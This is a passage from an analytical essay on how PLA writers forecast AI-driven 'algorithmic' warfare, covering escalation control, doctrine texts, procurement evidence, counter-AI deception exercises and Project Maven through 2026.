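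The connection makes sense, but they draw it themselves, and none of the passages they quote from Li mentions war control or escalation. Other sources support it better. The Taiwanese scholar 謝游麟 quotes Xi Jinping's report to the 2017 Party Congress, in which Xi called in a single sentence for faster development of military AI and for the ability to manage crises, contain war and win it. A PLA Daily article of 20 June 2019 treated prediction as a condition of control, citing Mao's remark in 1938 that without it "we" would be following the war around in circles instead of controlling it. Prediction and control were clearly linked in PLA thinking, whether or not Li had escalation in mind.

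### Control when both sides have algorithms

There is a decent case that better algorithms would make escalation easier to control. Wars can result from mistakes, and software that correctly identifies an approaching aircraft as a transport may prevent one. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, even theories of crisis behaviour that stress psychology and culture give information a central role. 贾 and 王 were optimistic for a different reason. They argued that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers and leave nuclear deterrence intact, and so help preserve a fragile balance.

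Li and the war control theorists wanted an advantage over the enemy, not a clearer view for both armies, and a faster side gains its advantage partly by leaving the other less time to think. If each side needs thirty minutes to decide on a strike and launch it, a headquarters that sees something odd on its radar may have twenty minutes to make inquiries before it has to assume an attack. If algorithms cut the thirty minutes to five on both sides, those twenty minutes are gone. Even when both systems work as intended, both generals have less chance of finding out that the radar had picked up a training flight.

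Li expected victory to come from earlier warning and faster decisions, which would allow "pre-emptive attacks" and greater surprise. These advantages would also make war harder to control, because an enemy who expects a surprise attack has good reason to strike first. Chinese authors later recognized this problem, and PLA Daily printed a warning about it in May 2020.

Two-sided control is also difficult when both sides attempt it, because the method is to attack the enemy's information systems. A government that wants to keep a war limited needs its own information systems to restrain its units and to see that the other side is holding back. Without them, it can't easily tell a measured step from the start of an all-out attack. Wang and Dotson note that Western analysts, including Lonnie Henley in 2007, had already criticized this line of Chinese thought as overconfident. The criticism still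 applied when NDU Press (2023) observed that Chinese writings on deterrence lacked assessments of which moves an adversary might take as escalation.

In the patrol example, the defender's best plan was to be unpredictable, and a good algorithm recommended it. If both armies have good algorithms, each will hide its next move, making the accurate prediction Li promised harder for both. This secrecy is another obstacle to limiting a war, because each side has to let the other see where it means to stop.

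Better algorithms can therefore give a government firmer control of its own forces, and they may calm a crisis if commanders use the time saved to check what they are seeing. But they don't give two governments control of a war between them. Leaders deciding whether to widen a war usually have more time than a missile defence crew, unless faster systems lower in the chain of command have already widened it.

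### The white paper of July 2019

The Chinese government took a public position that summer in its defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. Its 2015 predecessor had described war as moving rapidly towards informatized war. The new paper kept that judgment and added that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Iida's Japanese translation is closer to "the first signs are visible". The addition gave the theorists' subject official recognition, but the paper put informatized war first and did not adopt Li's claim that the algorithm game was replacing system confrontation.

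Thomas distrusted such modesty. The white paper also described the PLA as still completing its mechanization, which Thomas called "a total fabrication" and an example of the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong. He may be right, but an army can have some very advanced weapons while many of its units still use old equipment. Iida found no sign that the PLA had begun to organize units or deploy weapons specifically for intelligentized war, and expected it to concentrate for now on winning the "informatized local wars" of its existing strategy.

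## How the forecasts have held up, 2020 to 2026

A signed article in PLA Daily shows what its author thought and that the editors were willing to print it, but it does not prove that the high command agrees, still less that any unit trains differently as a result. Foreign analysts read such articles anyway, partly because official plans are a poor guide to what an army builds. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) note that critics can dismiss Beijing's public plans as "cheap talk", so the researchers also read what officers write. From 2020 on, the articles can be compared with better evidence, beginning with a textbook.

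### The textbook of 2020

The National Defense University, where Li Minghai taught, revised its *Science of Military Strategy* in August 2020. (The Academy of Military Science's 2013 book, which Wang and Dotson used, has the same title.) The university trains officers from senior colonel up, and this is one of their core texts. A team under the deputy commandant coordinated the chapters, so the book comes closer to an institution's view than any article does. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, in China Brief, compares it with the 2017 edition. Wuthnow thought the textbook's writers had probably seen secret documents, including the guidelines that serve as China's military strategy.

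Even so, the textbook isn't binding, unlike orders from the Central Military Commission, which issued a new outline for joint operations three months after the textbook came out. Teaching can lag far behind orders. Wuthnow pointed out that the university's book on campaigns, one level below strategy, dated from 2006.

The textbook took up intelligentization but not, as far as Wuthnow's comparison shows, the algorithm game. It still described local wars as informatized, though with "intelligentized features" that were becoming steadily more apparent. Most of the chapters on the individual services now called for intelligentized capabilities, and the navy's chapter called for "intelligentized equipment" where the 2017 edition had focused on mechanized and informatized systems. The textbook also named a new basic form of operations, "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which means close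 coordination on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and in the enemy's mind. Good software would help with that coordination, but Li had predicted that a contest of algorithms would replace the contest of systems.

Others read the book less cautiously. The introduction to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's machine translation into English, *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, calls it a "capstone document" on China's current strategy. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes much further and claims that the book made intelligentized war the dominant paradigm of future conflict. Mayer gives no page references for this, and the sentence Wuthnow quotes from page 185 is evidence against it. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, published four years after the book, the Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh (2024) still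 described a switch from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones as something the PLA might do.

### Fifty-two articles

The most systematic study of the press commentary is *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, two analysts at CNA, an American research organization. They collected 52 articles published in six Chinese outlets from 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping told the Party Congress to speed up military intelligentization, to 1 December 2020, and sorted them by theme. PLA Daily supplied 69 percent of the sample. Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined how the commentators described intelligentized war, what they expected of people and machines in it, and what consequences they predicted.

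They found that the articles debated the subject and did not set out a doctrine. Few authors defined intelligentized war. Human-machine teaming came up in 34 of the 52 articles. Most authors wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, and often cited the Marxist and Maoist view that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority, including Li, expected machines to take over eventually. Eleven articles raised ethical problems, such as who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians.

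Li did not originate the idea that war would become a contest between algorithms, which several other authors shared. In November 2017, two of them, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, called in PLA Daily for innovation in algorithms. This was seven months after Project Maven began and more than a year before Li's "algorithm game". Kania's long report came out that same month, too early to take their article into account, and the idea appeared in the PLA's newspaper earlier than her endnotes suggest.

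Some of the commentary in the sample also received little checking. In 2019, one author on a Chinese social science website cited unnamed media reports that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make large numbers of Iraqi insurgents surrender. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that opinions in the press may not match technical reality, and that their survey may not reflect what the PLA is building.

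In 2021, Kania still thought the PLA wanted to overtake the US military, not merely equal it. She expected its approach to differ from the American one because the PLA's strategic culture, organization and needs were different. She also noted that some Chinese military authors were more sceptical, and that people within the PLA probably still disagreed.

The phrase "algorithmic warfare" had also acquired another meaning. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, reported that Chinese theorists often used it for warfare in which humans and machines work together. They called this "an interesting parallel" to the language of Robert Work, who had signed the Maven memorandum. They do not name the theorists, and they describe the writings as "not authoritative". A PLA Daily article of February 2020 by Zhao Guolin and two co-authors used a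 similar term, 算法作战 ("algorithm operations"), more narrowly. It listed algorithm operations beside unmanned and cognitive operations as one of several capabilities that cyber and electronic warfare forces should build. Because the Chinese term could mean a whole kind of war, a way for people to work with machines, or a specialized capability, counting its appearances is a poor way to measure Maven's influence.

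### Speed

The forecast that war would get faster has held up best, although the figures printed in support of it are weak. Writing in PLA Daily (2021), Li Shihua and two co-authors gave a time for one complete OODA cycle in each of five wars:

| War | Claimed length of one cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
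| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time, for armed drones |

They concluded that war was gradually entering an age of 秒杀, "killing in seconds". They gave no source for any of the figures, which almost certainly measure different things. Three days is roughly how long American staffs took in 1991 to plan and carry out a day's air strikes across a whole theatre, while the last figure is for a single drone that carries both the camera and the missile. A pilot who spotted a tank in 1991 could also have attacked it within minutes.

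The figures are also weak evidence about AI. By these figures, the cycle had already fallen from three days to ten minutes by 2003, well before modern machine learning, and people remotely piloted the armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh. Most of the change came from better sensors, networks and precision weapons, a development PLA theorists call informatization.

The PLA's procurement requests are better evidence that it wants AI for speed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA asked for a "collaborative tactical cloud" that would respond quickly and support both firing and reconnaissance. In another, it asked for the means to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Other requests concerned fusing data from many sensors,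 choosing targets, and finding American ships and submarines.

A request for proposals is stronger evidence than an article, because someone in the PLA has to want the product and have money for it. It doesn't show that a supplier delivered the product or that it worked. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the requests were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but they had no access to classified purchases. They also withhold references to the individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

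The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow version of the forecast. The time between seeing a target and hitting it has shrunk, and the PLA is trying to shrink it further, but whole campaigns don't necessarily speed up as much. Suppose a headquarters needs two hours to work through its intelligence and six to agree on a plan. Software that cuts the two hours to one minute saves only about a quarter of the total. The staff would have to let the software make many of the decisions too in order to save the rest.

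### Better algorithms

In February 2020, PLA Daily printed a more careful account of algorithmic advantage than Li's, by Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng. They wrote that informatized war had kept the human in the loop, while intelligentized war would have "data in the loop". An army would need an advantage in data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors, in the computing power to combine that data, and in the algorithms to plan the battle. They added a fourth advantage, control of the weapons, because even the best plan would achieve nothing without it. In their account, an enemy facing all four would keep observing and orienting without ever reaching a decision.

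On this account, algorithmic warfare depends on more than algorithms, and many Chinese specialists thought other parts were weak. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. They were writing for other specialists, so they had less reason to try to impress the public.

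Chinese military writers worried a great deal about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Writers also repeated the old complaint that the PLA lacked combat data, and a system trained on exercises instead might behave differently in battle. Even real combat data would be hard to label, because nobody can be sure afterwards what every blip on the radar was. Others complained of poor underwater sensors, or of communication links too slow for drone video. The proposed remedies included simulated data, help from commercial firms, and algorithms that learn from small samples. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

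Bresnick treats advice to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacks it, since open criticism can damage a career in China. This is reasonable, but it may exaggerate the PLA's weaknesses, because engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field. Bresnick also acknowledges that the Chinese authors may not have known about the PLA's latest systems.

Li's boldest promise was that the better algorithm would predict the course of the battle. PLA Daily has since printed direct objections. In May 2020, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang gave two reasons why a simulation can be wrong. Its data or model may be bad, which its designers can correct. War is also partly random, so even the average of many runs may be far from the actual outcome. They concluded that simulations are unsuited to predicting results and should instead help staff officers understand a problem. A year later, Li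 Shihua and his co-authors agreed that commanders relying on experience alone had become too slow, but they thought the course of a battle was getting harder to predict, even with sensors everywhere.

PLA procurement documents still show an interest in prediction. Probasco and colleagues found one request for software that would sort events by time and place and predict "the future direction of such events". They also report that the PLA values decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. None of the 52 articles in the CNA survey had recommended AI for that purpose, though the PLA had long criticized some of its officers as unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. The PLA may have been more willing to acknowledge this use of AI in procurement documents than in the newspaper.

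PLA doctrine still treats war as a confrontation of systems, which Li expected a contest of algorithms to replace. Probasco and colleagues describe the PLA's main theory of war as "system destruction", a version of that confrontation. AI has an important role in it, helping to find the enemy's weak points.

A PLA exercise shows how an apparent advantage in algorithms can become a liability. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese training in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that software misidentifies it, and to feed false data into the enemy's systems. Defense One (2025) recounts the exercise, in which the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real guns. Blue fired at them,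 which revealed the position of its own guns, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

This is a single exercise, and presumably one that the PLA was happy to publicize, but it supports the concern PLA authors raised in 2019 that false information could mislead an algorithm. Faster targeting did not protect Blue and may well have made things worse, since Red could use every quick shot at a decoy to work out where to aim. In response, PLA commanders are also drilling their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

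Better algorithms are clearly worth having, and both the PLA and its critics act as if they are. There is no comparable support for the claim that algorithms can almost decide a war before it starts. Chinese and American forces have not fought each other since the Korean War, so the claim is untested in the case Li had in mind.

### Control of escalation

The idea that algorithms would help a government control a war has held up worst, and Chinese authors supplied many of the objections. Writing in PLA Daily in May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei set out the risks of military AI. They began with arms racing, which they called a prisoner's dilemma, a situation where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Neither great power can be sure of its AI systems, but neither dares to let the other get ahead, so both will probably field systems they don't fully trust.

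Those systems would then meet on the battlefield, where several acting at once would complicate the environment and make accidents more likely. Xu and Yang imagined software that locks on to targets such as missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as a war begins. The other side would have less time to respond and so a stronger motive to strike first. They also saw that an enemy may mistake an unmanned craft on patrol for one that is about to attack.

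Pollpeter and Kerrigan reported no Chinese discussion of how first strikes might cause escalation. Xu and Yang's article appeared during the period that study covered, in the newspaper that supplied most of its sample, so the finding describes the 52 articles sampled and not Chinese military writing as a whole. Many other authors did treat the ability to strike first simply as an advantage, and one called it an "eternal winning mechanism".

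Articles in specialist journals were gloomier. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that the new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Some feared cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The writers generally wanted China to develop the technology anyway, as one would expect from Xu and Yang's prisoner's dilemma. Qi (2022), at Peking University, argued in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* that AI could cause trouble by working badly, for example by misidentifying a target, or by working well enough to frighten the other side into acting early.

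These arguments are about incentives, and no war between nuclear powers has tested them. The optimistic case is also untested, and it needs an explanation of why two governments would use their faster systems to restrain themselves. China's official diplomacy has done little to resolve the disagreement. In 2018 China told a United Nations expert group that it favoured banning only weapons that operate with no human control at all, a definition that leaves out nearly everything either side is likely to build.

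The procurement requests raise a newer problem. If the PLA uses AI to read news and social media for signs of political tension, its leaders may come to rely partly on that software to understand a crisis. Probasco and colleagues warn that this could complicate signalling and deterrence. For example, a foreign president might give a belligerent speech for a domestic audience and send a conciliatory message in private, and software that collects only public sources would miss the private message.

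### Maven and the Chinese commentary in 2026

Project Maven has expanded beyond the task that Robert Work gave it in 2017. Probasco and colleagues list the Maven Smart System, along with Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta, as software that supports military decisions, a category that includes tools for choosing targets. In the project's first year, Shanahan had named targeting and command among its later uses, so the foreign readers who suspected that it was about more than drone video were right.

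The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026 to speed up the use of AI in combat, intelligence and administration. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, military planning in January and February shifted towards "autonomous algorithmic kill chains". The strategy doesn't support a claim that strong, because an order to adopt AI faster isn't evidence that machines are choosing targets without people.

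Some American authors now make arguments similar to those Chinese authors made in 2019. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman 2026), published in a US military journal, argues that armed forces racing to deploy AI are running "the wrong race" and should seek "analytic superiority". This means an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and getting those models into military systems, while degrading the enemy's ability to do the same. The idea is close to Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's chain of data, computing power, algorithms and weapons, and neither treats the algorithm as enough to win alone.

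In China, intelligentization remains official policy, and RAND (2026) describes it as a top priority of Xi Jinping. Chinese writers still use the language of competing algorithms, though often for more specific problems than when Li was writing. In January 2026, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defense University wrote about the contest between drones and the weapons that shoot them down. They reported that experts expected a much faster tempo, in which forces destroy a target as soon as they find it, and a more prominent role for 算法对抗, "algorithmic confrontation".

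Two other articles from that month appeared on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Chinascope summarized both in English. The first was about electronic warfare. Its author thought AI was moving from experiment to deployment in that field and algorithms were becoming decisive. This is plausible for jamming, because a radio that changes frequency many times a second leaves no time for a person to respond. The author still recommended decoys, spare communication links and mobile monitoring stations for when the enemy's algorithm is also good. In the second article, according to Chinascope, the author counted algorithms, data, networks and intelligence among the decisive factors in combat.
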